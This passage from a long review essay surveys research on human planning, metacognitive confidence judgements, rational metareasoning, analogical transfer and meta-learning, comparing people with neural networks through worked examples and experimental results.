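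The effect was small, partly because routes through central places often also pass through places with many links. The networks also didn't clearly set subgoals. One type, which could fill in the places on a route in any order, tended to fill in less central places at the beginning and the end, and the most central ones in between. If it had worked like Correa's participants, it might have filled in the most central place first. A preference for central places can therefore arise without a meta-level decision about how to split up a journey, so the human preference alone doesn't show that people make such decisions.

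The networks' preference rose sharply early in training and then shrank as they mastered the exceptions. Li and McClelland suggest testing whether people's preference also fades as they get to know a map.

### How separate the parts are

Path counting assumes that a solver can work on one part of a problem while ignoring the rest. *A weighted constraint satisfaction approach to human goal-directed decision making* (Li and McClelland, 2022) tested whether people do this in mazes. A hundred people found the shortest way around two walls. They then saw the same maze as the first half of a larger one, where they had to pass through a gap before heading for a final goal. The position of the final goal did not affect the best way to reach the gap.

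People chose the best first direction in 92.3% of the small mazes and 88.0% of the larger ones, where they took about 0.4 seconds longer to move. Their choices leaned slightly towards the side the final goal was on. Li and McClelland favour the explanation that people weigh everything at once, giving less weight to whatever matters less at the moment, and never split the problem in two. The more accurate participants gave the irrelevant goal less weight. If people split the problem cleanly, they should be slower in the larger mazes but equally accurate, so these results are fairly strong evidence against a clean split, at least for mazes that people can see whole.

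Leaking between parts reduces accuracy when the parts are separate, but it can help when they depend on one another, as the traveller's hotel and concert did.

### Joining the parts

On Correa's maps, combining partial results takes almost no effort because each leg of a journey begins where the last one ended. It is harder when the solution to one part affects what counts as a good solution to another, since the solver then has to keep several partial results in mind and compare them.

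The best-known account of this difficulty is cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s. In this theory, the load a task puts on working memory depends on how many items a person must consider together because they affect one another. Learning the names of twenty stations takes a long time but puts little load on working memory, because the traveller can learn each name separately. Planning an itinerary with five connections takes less time but creates much more load, because each connection depends on the last.

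Sweller applied cognitive load theory to means-ends analysis. A student using this method has to keep track of the present state, the goal, the difference between them and any unfinished subgoals. This leaves little capacity for noticing what kind of problem it is and what usually works on it, so the student may solve the problem but learn almost nothing from it. In experiments by Sweller and others, novices often learned more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems themselves. This fits the theory, but what counts as one item in working memory depends on what a person already knows, so it is hard to measure the load of a task without first seeing how well people do on it. Most of this research is about what students learn from lessons and doesn't look closely at how people combine partial solutions.

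There is less direct evidence on how people combine partial results than on how they break problems down, and much of it comes from mental arithmetic. Abramovich and Goldfarb (2015), in *Activation of the intermediate sum in intentional and automatic calculations*, showed 18 people three digits one after another, such as 4, 2 and 9, and asked for the total and whether a certain digit had appeared. People wrongly accepted the intermediate sum (here 6) 18.0% of the time, but other absent digits only 1.8% of the time. Even when they correctly rejected the intermediate sum, they took about a fifth of a second longer. A partial result seems to stay in mind after it has been used, and people can mistake it for part of the original problem.

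Abramovich and Goldfarb also cite a finding that, when a second step needs the result of the first, people begin the second step too early and use the original number instead. The traveller would make the same kind of mistake if she decided to change hotels and then worked out her evening bus from the old one. Both mistakes concern what is carried from one step to the next, and a person could make them while solving every part correctly.

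It is less clear which parts of working memory people use to combine partial results. *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* (2016) describes people doing long sums in their heads by silently repeating the running total while keeping track of which numbers they have already added. Two experiments in *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* (2014) suggested that monitoring and updating information matter more than holding an image in mind. *Effects of Working Memory, Strategy Use, and Single-Step Mental Addition* (2019), a paper on Chinese schoolchildren, calls the findings on the separate components of working memory "quite mixed".

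A correct partial result in a sum stays correct, but in most other problems a later part can show that an earlier decision was wrong. Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, studied this with an H-shaped maze. A ball enters the crossbar, disappears, and turns left or right, then up or down, to one of four exits. Clicks mark the two turns and the arrival. The arms have different lengths, so a listener can infer from the two intervals between clicks which way the ball probably went.

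The best strategy is to compare both intervals with all four exits at once. The 47 participants' behaviour was closer to choosing left or right from the first interval, then up or down from the second, and reconsidering the first choice if the second interval fit neither exit. In a laboratory version with four people, participants' eyes jumped to the other side of the maze more often when they had first looked in the wrong direction.

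Follow-up experiments suggest why people work in this order. People did poorly when they had to follow four hidden balls at once, so they probably can't consider all the exits in parallel. Their judgements also became noisier when they heard the clicks before they saw the maze and had to compare the two from memory. So when people revise an earlier decision, they rely on a degraded memory of the evidence for it.

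Ramadan and colleagues then trained neural networks on the same task. Networks that could attend to the whole maze used the best strategy. The networks resembled people only when the researchers limited them to one side at a time, added noise to their memory whenever they went back, and trained them to choose the exit that best fitted their own noisy measurements. People may therefore take this problem in stages to cope with narrow attention and imperfect memory. If so, a machine without those limits would not need to.

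## How people judge their progress and decide how long to think

A traveller who has chosen a bad halfway town has to notice the mistake before she can change her route. She also has to decide when to stop planning and buy a ticket. Psychologists study the first ability by asking people how sure they are at different points in a task. Computer scientists have worked out mathematically when further thought is worthwhile, which gives psychologists a standard to compare people with.

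### Judgements before, during and after a task

Research on these judgements began with memory. In 1965 the psychologist J. T. Hart studied the feeling of knowing, the sense that an answer is in memory even though it won't come to mind. Proust credits Hart with showing that this feeling predicts fairly reliably whether people will remember. Very young children seem to have a similar sense. In one memory task, three-year-olds could skip questions, but the experimenters later made them answer the skipped ones too. The children did better on the questions they had accepted than on the ones they had skipped.

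A judgement of learning is a person's prediction, after studying something, of whether they will recall it later. In Nelson and Narens's account of a student preparing for an exam, this prediction determines what she studies next. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) rewrites that account as instructions for a computer. The student divides her time in inverse proportion to how well she feels she knows each item. If she has 50 minutes for two lists and rates her knowledge of them at 0.8 and 0.2, she spends 10 minutes on the first and 40 on the second. If her ratings are wrong, she may spend most of her time on the list she knows better.

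Reasoning takes longer than recall and can change direction, so people have more chances to judge how it is going. *Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) distinguishes several such judgements, which appear here with the two from memory research.

| Judgement | When it arises | Decision it may steer |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of knowing | Before an answer comes to mind | Search memory longer, or look it up |
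| Judgement of learning | After studying | Study more, or move on |
| Judgement of solvability | On first seeing a problem | Try it, skip it or get help |
| Feeling of rightness | With the first answer | Keep the answer, or rethink |
| Intermediate confidence | While working | Answer now, or try another strategy |
| Final confidence | After settling on an answer | Give it, say "don't know" or get help |

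### How the judgements steer effort

Ackerman sums up the field's central idea as "monitoring drives control" in *Heuristic Cues for Meta-Reasoning Judgments*. To test this idea on first impressions, experimenters ask people for the first answer that comes to mind, often under a deadline. People then rate how right it feels and take as long as they like to reconsider.

In one popular problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Across problems like this, people spend little time reconsidering an answer that feels right and rarely change it, but they think longer and change it more often when it feels doubtful.

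People tend to think longer when they doubt their first answer. The doubt may control the effort, but a hard problem could also cause both the doubt and the delay. Ackerman and Thompson report that people often keep their first answer after reconsidering it, so when the final answer is right, it was often right from the start. This is a difficulty for theories in which slow, deliberate thought corrects quick intuitions.

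In studies of longer problems, experimenters ask people to rate their confidence every few seconds. Confidence tends to rise as people work, but the confidence they require before answering falls. Early on, they answer only if they are fairly sure. Later, they sometimes give an answer they think has a 20% chance of being right, even when they could say "I don't know". Lowering the standard can be sensible, since someone who has made no progress in ten minutes has little reason to expect much from another minute.

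Researchers know less about giving up, because most experiments don't let people do it. People waste time on unsolvable problems, which are often hard to recognise. They also collect more information than they need, even when they have to pay for it and it can't help them. Ackerman and Thompson suggest that people aim for a certain level of confidence, and that extra information raises confidence whether or not it is useful.

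### When the cues mislead

People can't directly observe how likely they are to be right, so they infer it from cues, usually without knowing which ones. The most common cue is how easily an answer comes. Ackerman and Thompson describe an experiment that manipulated this ease by showing people a puzzle, such as an anagram or an equation, followed by a proposed solution. People accepted both correct and incorrect solutions more often when they appeared 50 milliseconds after the puzzle than when they appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds.

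Cues can also mislead people. The letters HIWEN and HNWEI both rearrange to "whine". People expect anagrams they can pronounce, such as HIWEN, to be easier, but they are harder. Familiar subject matter can make people worse at logic problems, because they bring in what they already believe, yet it makes them more confident.

Knowing about a misleading cue doesn't always help. People who have seen the solution to an anagram can normally allow for this when they judge how hard the anagram would be for someone else, but Proust reports that they can't when they have to do two things at once.

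On one view that Proust describes, confidence tracks how consistently a person would give the same answer, and not necessarily whether the answer is true. When people choose between two answers, their speed and confidence predict which answer most other people will choose, whether or not it is right. For example, someone who quickly and confidently names Sydney as the capital of Australia, rather than Canberra, is making a mistake that many other people make.

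The cues do carry some information. For example, people feel less sure about problems that suggest two conflicting answers, like the one about the bat and the ball, and those problems are harder. But a feeling is reliable only if it has gone along with success in the past. This matters for generalisation because ease may stop being a sign of correctness on unfamiliar problems, so people's monitoring could fail when they most need it.

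### Calibration and discrimination

A person can be good at judging her own answers in two ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

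ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Discrimination, which psychologists also call resolution, means being more confident when right than when wrong. A common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence ratings give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

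Suppose three travellers each answer ten questions about a city and get six right.

| Traveller | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1 |
| Clara | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated but can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones. Ben is always more confident in his right answers than in his wrong ones, but his confidence in the wrong ones is far too high, so his ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Clara has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. She is more confident in the right answer in 12 pairs, less confident in 2 and equally confident in 10. Counting each tie as half, her score for telling right answers from wrong ones is (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

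Training can reduce people's overconfidence without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Ackerman and Thompson cite a study in which teaching students to solve difficult logic problems had this effect. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence rating would do the same, because it changes the ECE but not the AUROC.

People who are overconfident on one reasoning task tend to be overconfident on others, but how well their confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones varies more from task to task. Poor performers tend to overestimate how well they did, and good performers tend to underestimate it. Some of this pattern would appear even if everyone were equally bad at guessing their own score, since someone with the lowest possible score can't underestimate it.

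Both measures apply equally to language models, and some scaffolds use a model's confidence to decide whether it should try again.

### What another step of thought is worth

Confidence helps only if it leads to a good decision about what to do next. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out a theory of such decisions in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), building on an idea that the statistician I. J. Good had put forward in the 1960s. Their theory, rational metareasoning, treats thinking as an action with costs and benefits. The value of a computation is

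VOC = E[value of the best option after thinking] − value of the best option now − cost

where E stands for the average over what the thinking might reveal.

Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is worth either 13 or 5, with equal probability. B is worth 9 on average, so without further thought the best choice is A. If the chooser finds out what B is worth, she takes B when it is worth 13 and A otherwise, so she gets (13 + 10) / 2 = 11.5 on average. Finding out adds 1.5, so it is worthwhile only if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 1.5 to her.

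If B were worth either 9 or 5, finding out which wouldn't help, because she would choose A either way. Liu's (1999) *Rational Metareasoning*, which summarises a book chapter by Russell and Wefald, lists these as the two cases where computing isn't worthwhile: the time lost outweighs the gain, or the result can't change the choice.

Checking an answer works the same way. Suppose a wrong answer loses 10 points, and a check uses up 3 points and always catches a mistake. The average gain from a check is then 10 times the chance of a mistake, minus 3, so checking is worthwhile when that chance is above 30%. Anna estimates the chance at 40% for every answer, so she checks all ten and loses 30 points. Ben estimates it at 15% at most, so he checks none and loses 40. Clara checks the five answers she is unsure of and misses one mistake among the others, so she loses 25. Ben loses the most despite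 having the best discrimination. If he learned that his "85%" answers were always wrong, he would check only those four and lose 12.

A planner who looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Suppose A is still worth 10, and B is a tour in two halves, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. Looking up one half can't change the choice, since even a good result raises B's average only to 9. But if both halves are good, B is worth 12. Someone who looks up the second half only when the first is good makes 1.5 enquiries and gains 0.5 points on average, before any deduction for the enquiries. This is worthwhile if the deduction is less than a third of a point per enquiry, but a planner who looks only one step ahead would never make the first one.

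Deciding whether to think also takes thought, which is a problem for the theory. Fully weighing the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it requires would often take longer than solving the problem carefully. People could come close to the ideal only by using a less demanding method.

### Whether people plan this way

Psychologists at Princeton and three other institutions compared people with an ideal planner by making the steps of planning visible. In the first experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Each of 16 places hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a place revealed its value but took three seconds, a delay that stood in for the effort of thinking. People could stop clicking and move whenever they liked. The researchers then calculated which place an ideal planner would click on next, given the values already revealed, and when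 it would stop.

People earned 0.92 points per round less than the best possible result for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned. In 81.5% of clicks they explored a route that was the most promising at the time, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. But an ideal planner stops mainly because the best route is well ahead of the second best, and people responded to that gap only about a third as strongly as the ideal planner. The ideal planner was the best description of 45 participants, and a simple rule of always exploring the most promising route was the best description of 41.

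A second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large gains and losses came along each route. People tended to compare the starts of the routes when the large amounts came at the start, and to follow one route to its end when they came at the end. The ideal planner predicted both patterns, but no single rule did.

In a third experiment people could click anywhere, and they began at the far end when the large amounts were there. When the amounts were similar everywhere, they still worked forwards from the start, and 92.4% of their clicks followed on from a place they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the ideal planner. The same preference appeared when 93 people, acting as travel agents, looked up hotel prices to find a cheap route between two cities. The ideal planner predicted their searches best only after the researchers added this preference to it.

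These experiments provide good evidence that people adjust what they think about, as well as how much. However, the participants practised with immediate feedback. Everything they had revealed also stayed on the screen, so they didn't have to hold a half-finished plan in mind, which people often find difficult.

The experiments also don't explain how people come so close to the ideal strategy. The spider task has over four billion possible states of knowledge, too many for anyone to calculate that strategy in their head, and a planner that looked only one step ahead generally predicted people's clicks poorly. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) propose one answer in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*. They built a neural network, modelled on a theory of the prefrontal cortex, that learns which computations to perform.

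### Learning which strategy to use

Often people don't plan each step of thought but choose among methods they already know. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict, from visible features of a problem, how well each method will work and how long it will take. They then choose the method with the best balance:

VOC(method, problem) = expected reward − (value of a unit of time × expected time)

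This avoids most of the effort of thinking about thinking, because the prediction is only a weighted sum of a few features. Earlier theories held that people learn which method works best, either on average or for a type of problem.

To distinguish between the theories, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 people two ways to sort a list of numbers. Cocktail sort sweeps back and forth, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort combines short sorted lists into longer ones. A fully reversed list of 64 numbers takes 2,016 comparisons with cocktail sort but only 192 with merge sort. But each comparison took people about 0.2 seconds in cocktail sort and 1.1 seconds in merge sort, so cocktail sort is faster for lists that are short or almost in order.

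After 11 practice lists, people chose a sorting method for each of several new lists. They picked merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, where it was better, and for 30% of the long lists that were almost in order and 27% of the short ones, where it was worse. Overall, 83% of people chose merge sort more often where it was better. The new theory predicted 70.5%, and the best version of an older theory, with categories designed for this experiment, predicted 59%.

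People practised on lists of at most 32 numbers, but their choice of method generalised to long test lists of 49 to 64. This is a modest example of meta-reasoning carrying over to new problems. The experimenters had taught people both methods, though, and never made them sort the long lists.

Two more experiments tested whether people learn how much to think. In the first, 100 people chose between gambles in a game where studying the odds wasted time. With practice, the share of gambles where they looked at any possible payoffs fell from 37% to 19%. They earned more points per second and about as many per decision. In the second, 144 people first played a game in which small gambles weren't worth much thought, and then one in which those gambles were the only way to win points. The share of small gambles they examined rose from 49% to 59%. Both times people moved in the right direction but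 stopped well short of the ideal. They still studied some gambles they should have skipped and skipped many they should have studied.

### Why people might need meta-reasoning

Griffiths, Callaway and colleagues (2019), in *Doing more with less*, argue that people can solve such a wide range of problems because they make good use of limited computation, through meta-reasoning, and of limited experience, through meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning what kinds of things there are to learn. For example, a traveller who has visited twenty cities knows that metro maps distort distances and that museums often close one day a week, so she needs less time to learn her way around the next city.

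Griffiths (2020) argues in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that people need good expectations to begin with, because they have less than a million hours to learn and can't copy experience from someone else's brain. The language model GPT-3, by contrast, was trained on more text than a person could speak nonstop in 5,000 years. People also have only one brain of fixed size, so they have to choose what to use it for.

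On this view, breaking a problem into parts is a response to limited computation. A computer with a large enough table can solve any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers work through subgoals such as completing one side and need about 50 moves, but their method fits in a short booklet. Similarly, Go experts have found some moves by computer programs alien because they could not see what goal the moves served.

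Griffiths accepts, as Johnson and colleagues do, that machines without these limits might not show the same traits. In his talk *Humans* (2019), though, he doubted that more data and computation alone would make machines as general as people. Language models have since become far more general largely that way, which is evidence against his view. But his case for meta-reasoning still applies to any machine that has to answer quickly or with little computation, such as a self-driving car that must decide before it reaches a junction.

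## Whether these abilities explain human generalisation

People who plan and monitor well may generalise well only because they also know a great deal. Few experiments change how people think about a problem without changing what they know about it. Experiments on analogy come closest, because a person can have the solution to a problem in memory and still fail to use it.

### Using an old solution on a new problem

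In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a story and then a puzzle. In the story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off mines on the roads, so he sends small groups down many roads and they arrive together. In the puzzle, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet.

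Only 8% of students who hadn't read a story found the solution, compared with 76% of those who had read the original story and been told it might help. Of those who read a different story, in which the general spreads his troops over the roads to put on an impressive parade, 49% found it. The troops move in the same way in both stories, but the parade has nothing to do with overpowering a target.

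Gick and Holyoak then tested whether students would use the story without being told it was relevant. Students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones, supposedly for a study of memory. One group then read that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 of its 12 students solved the puzzle. In the group that didn't read this, 3 of the 15 students solved it, and 12 said using the stories had never occurred to them. Both groups remembered the fortress story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 details.

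This is good evidence that knowing something isn't enough to generalise from it. The hint showed students where to look but added nothing about tumours or armies. Choosing where to look is a meta-level decision, and the experimenters made it for them. A student with good metacognition might have noticed that she was stuck and searched her memory for anything similar, but most students didn't. *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* (Bauernschmidt) replicated the benefit of a hint. According to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), people who recall a suitable earlier example usually apply it well.

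### What comparing examples adds

If people miss the connection because they remember the story as being about generals and forts, remembering it more abstractly might help. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tested whether people transfer more after forming a schema, a general description of a type of problem and its solution. People rarely formed a schema from one story. Needham and Begg (1991) report that students seldom transferred the principle unprompted even when the experimenter stated it or drew a diagram of it. Reading two stories with the same solution did help.

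*Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) tested the effect of comparing two stories separately from the effect of reading them. All the students read and summarised two stories, and some also wrote down how the stories were alike. The table shows these results beside those from 1980. "In the end" includes students who succeeded only after a hint.

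| Before the tumour puzzle, students... | Number of students | Solved it without a hint | Solved it in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| read no story | 50 | 8% | no hint given |
| memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones | 15 | 20% | no hint given |
| memorised the fortress story alone | 17 | 41% | 76% |
| summarised two stories with the same solution | 19 | 16% | 74% |
| summarised and compared two such stories | 19 | 47% | 68% |
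| compared two such stories, then did something else for half an hour | 35 | 11% | 71% |
| compared two such stories a week earlier, in another room | 15 | 7% | 47% |

Comparing the stories roughly tripled the number of students who saw the connection without a hint, but it made no difference to how many could use the stories once they had a hint. So comparison seems to help people notice that something they know is relevant. The groups were small, though, and the percentages were inconsistent. For example, students who read only one relevant story and made no comparison did slightly better without a hint (25%) than those who read two.

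The benefit also disappeared after people spent half an hour filling in a questionnaire for another study. To get unprompted transfer a week later, Catrambone and Holyoak had to use three stories, ask detailed questions that drew attention to what the stories had in common, and reword the puzzle to emphasise a feature it shared with them. So people can learn to recognise a type of problem, but here they needed a lot of help from someone who already knew the type.

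People need much less help when the old and new problems look alike. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) asked psychology students how to mend the filament inside a sealed light bulb with a laser that would shatter the glass at full strength. Some of the students had a textbook that explained the tumour puzzle and had discussed it in class three to seven days earlier. Without a hint, 81% of these students suggested several weak lasers, compared with 10% of the others. A laser resembles a ray far more than an army does. But the textbook and class discussion probably also taught the solution more thoroughly than a short story could, so the likeness may not account for the whole difference.

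Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature of a new problem activates memories that share it, and that a memory comes to mind when it has received enough activation. This would happen without deliberate reflection. It would also explain why far transfer is rare, since problems from distant fields share few obvious features.

### Combining what one has just learned

People do much better when the new problem is a new combination of familiar parts. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) measured this with an invented language whose instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" makes the colour before it appear three times, "blicket" puts the colours on either side of it in the order first, second, first, and "kiki" swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after.

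To work out "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a participant starts with "wif blicket dax", which means green, red, green. "Kiki" then moves "lug" (blue) to the front, so the answer is blue, green, red, green.

Participants saw two examples of each of the last three words and then had to interpret instructions they hadn't seen. They got 84.3% right when the instruction used one such word, 76.0% when they had to combine several, and 72.5% when the instruction was longer than any they had studied. An answer counted as right only if every circle was correct. The researchers also trained recurrent neural networks, then a common choice for such tasks, on the same 14 examples. None got more than 2.5% of the test instructions right.

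These figures leave out people who failed attention checks or didn't master the examples. Including everyone lowers the 84.3% to 72.0%, which is still far better than guessing. The examples stayed on the screen throughout, so the task required little memory.

In about a quarter of the wrong answers, people treated every word as the name of one colour. In 23.3% of the wrong answers to instructions containing "kiki", they joined the two parts in the order of the words instead of swapping them. In a further experiment, 29 people guessed at the meaning of instructions in such a language without seeing any examples. More than half matched one circle to each word, kept the words' order and used a different colour for each word. People evidently arrive with assumptions about how a language works, and these lead to both right and wrong answers.

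The experiment shows that people generalise to new combinations and longer instructions, but not that metacognition is the reason, because the experimenters neither measured nor altered how participants checked their work. One participant might have tested each guess against the examples on the screen, while another might have found the right reading immediately because it was the kind of rule she expected.

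### Teaching people to plan and monitor

A more direct approach is to teach people metacognitive strategies and see whether they improve. Education researchers have done this hundreds of times, mostly with schoolchildren. They usually report the result as Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of the taught and untaught groups divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If g is 0.5, the average taught student does better than about 69% of the untaught ones.

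de Boer, Donker and colleagues (2018), in *Long-Term Effects of Metacognitive Strategy Instruction on Student Academic Performance*, combined the results of 48 teaching programmes that had tested students twice. The effect on school performance was 0.50 at the end of the programme and 0.63 at a later test. Students from poorer families gained the most in the long run. Earlier reviews had found average effects between 0.40 and 0.71 for teaching learning strategies more generally.

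*Are metacognition interventions in young children effective?* (Eberhart, Schäfer and Bryce, 2025) reviewed 67 studies of preschool and elementary school children and found a similar effect straight after teaching (0.48), but a smaller one at follow-up (0.29). Its average also covers outcomes other than school performance, such as children's belief in their own abilities, which improved only at follow-up. This, or the children's ages, may explain why the reviews differ. The benefit often seems to outlast the lessons, but it may not grow.

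An effect of 0.5 is large for education, but it is less clear what kind of generalisation it represents. Eberhart and colleagues note that teachers typically give these lessons within a school subject, for instance by asking children to check their understanding as they read or to plan a piece of writing before they start. A child who learns to plan her essays and then writes better ones has shown near transfer, which is improvement on tasks much like those she practised. She hasn't shown that she can plan a chemistry experiment any better. De Boer and colleagues report that earlier reviews found smaller effects when ordinary teachers or computers gave the lessons than when researchers did, although Eberhart and colleagues found the opposite for two of their outcomes. The earlier reviews also found smaller effects on standardised tests than on tests made for a particular study. If gains shrink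 as tests become less like the lessons, a test in a different subject might show very little improvement.

Reviews of other kinds of cognitive training give more reason for caution. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) examined whether schoolwork or general reasoning improves after practising memory tasks, learning music or learning chess, which seems promising because players constantly plan ahead and check their plans. The benefits were smaller in better-designed studies, and close to zero when the comparison group also did something new and engaging, which suggests that attention and enthusiasm had produced much of the apparent gain. In a separate review of memory training in children, Sala and Gobet found an effect size of 0.46 on memory tasks and only 0.12 on other abilities.

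A defender of metacognitive teaching can reply that these programmes exercise a capacity or teach a game, whereas a lesson on planning gives children advice and tells them when to use it. This difference may matter, since Catrambone and Holyoak cite studies in which students who learned an abstract rule in statistics or algebra, together with examples, often applied it without prompting. But such rules are much more specific than "check your progress", and they apply to a recognisable type of problem. Sala and Gobet's results don't rule out far transfer from general advice, but they are a reason not to assume it, and the averages from classroom studies don't demonstrate it.

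### The case for domain knowledge

If general training rarely carries over from one field to another, perhaps people generalise well only where they know a lot. The classic evidence comes from *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973), in which a master, a strong amateur and a beginner saw positions from real games for five seconds each and tried to rebuild them from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner.

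A generally better memory should have helped the master on the random boards too. Chase and Simon concluded that he recognised familiar groups of pieces and could remember a group as easily as the beginner remembered a single piece. Later studies with more players found that masters do have a small advantage on random boards.

A chess master rarely sees the same middle-game position twice, but each new position is made of familiar groups of pieces, many of which suggest a move. The master could therefore play a new position well without monitoring himself any more carefully than a beginner does. The same explanation fits the physics doctoral students in Chi and colleagues' study, who sorted problems by the law that would solve them. Someone who sees a problem as one about conservation of energy will probably remember other energy problems, and so has less trouble with the step at which Gick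 and Holyoak's students failed.

Tricot and Sweller (2014), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Why Teaching Generic Skills Does Not Work*, go further. They argue that humans have evolved to pick up general skills, such as working back from the goal to the present situation, without being taught. Since everyone already has these skills, lessons in them add little, and differences in performance come mainly from what people know about the subject. Knowledge also relieves working memory, as it did for the chess master. As evidence, Tricot and Sweller cite the shortage of controlled experiments showing far transfer from general lessons.

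Their argument explains a lot, including why the traveller who has seen twenty cities does so well in the next one. But knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Gick and Holyoak's two groups had equal knowledge and very different results. The hint helped only because students had the story to draw on, and most students who had the story but no hint failed to use it.

The classroom results also fit poorly with the view that lessons in general skills add little. Tricot and Sweller could answer that children improved in the subjects in which they practised, so they may have learned how to write essays rather than how to plan. That answer is hard to rule out with the existing averages, but it makes the two explanations harder to separate. De Boer and colleagues report that the most effective programmes taught students when, why and how to use a strategy, as well as how to plan. This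 is both knowledge and metacognition in Flavell's original sense. The remaining disagreement is about how widely such knowledge applies. To settle it, an experiment would have to teach the knowledge in one subject and test it in another.

### The case for learned expectations

Another rival explanation is that people have learned good expectations from many earlier tasks and apply them without reflecting. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Meta-learned models of cognition* that no way of learning beats any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a good learner is one whose assumptions suit the problems it meets.

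They illustrate this with a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 centimetres long, and wants to predict the length of the next one. The average of the three is 14.3. But suppose she knows that species' average lengths cluster around 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 3, and that individuals within a species vary with a standard deviation of 2. Her best estimate then weighs what she knows about species in general against the three insects, whose lengths add up to 43:

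(10/3² + 43/2²) / (1/3² + 3/2²) ≈ 13.8

If species differed less, with a standard deviation of 1, the biologist should estimate only 11.9 from the same three insects. Her conclusion from three examples should therefore depend heavily on what she has learned from other species.

She could do this sum deliberately, but Binz and colleagues explain how a neural network can learn to behave as if it did the sum. Researchers show the network a few lengths from one species, have it predict the next one, adjust its weights, and repeat this with many species. The predictions that follow from the correct assumptions score best on average, so training pushes the network towards them. Afterwards it can make a sensible prediction from three insects of a species that was not in its training data. It is never given an explicit description of how species vary, and it has no separate step for thinking about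 its own reasoning.

Animals can also learn in this way. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2020) describes an early experiment in which monkeys saw two new objects every six trials, with the reward under the same object for all six. The best strategy is to guess once, then stay with that object if the reward was under it and switch if it wasn't. The monkeys learned to do this, but only after seeing a great many pairs of objects. An observer who saw only the last few pairs might think they had a remarkable ability to learn from a single example.

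Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, applied the same idea to the invented language of coloured circles. They trained a small transformer on 100,000 miniature languages, each with its own words and rules. In each language, the network saw example instructions and had to interpret new ones. Lake and Baroni then fixed its weights and gave it the language that people had learned. The network answered 82.4% of the instructions correctly, compared with 80.7% for people. On instructions with longer answers than those in the examples, the network got 77.8% right and people got 72.5%.

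The close match is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them. A more telling result is that, in the best of ten training runs, the network got every instruction right when it always gave its most probable answer. Even so, this shows that practice on many related tasks can be enough for this sort of generalisation, without hand-written rules or an instruction to plan and check.

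The network's success depended on the new language being similar in kind to the ones it had practised on. On two established tests of language understanding, networks trained with a simplified version of this procedure got almost everything right when the questions involved new words or new pairings of words, and everything wrong when they involved longer answers or new sentence structures. People can solve at least some problems they haven't practised for in this way. Lake and Baroni also say that their procedure isn't a realistic account of how children learn, since children don't practise on 100,000 invented languages. They think the general principle may still apply, because children become better at learning words as they grow up.

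Other experiments suggest that people and such networks learn different things from the same material. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which players uncover tiles on a seven-by-seven grid to find all the red ones while revealing as few blue ones as possible. In some grids the red tiles followed a simple rule, such as forming a rectangle or a symmetrical pattern. In others they followed no rule, but the researchers matched the grids' statistics to those of the first set, such as how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour.

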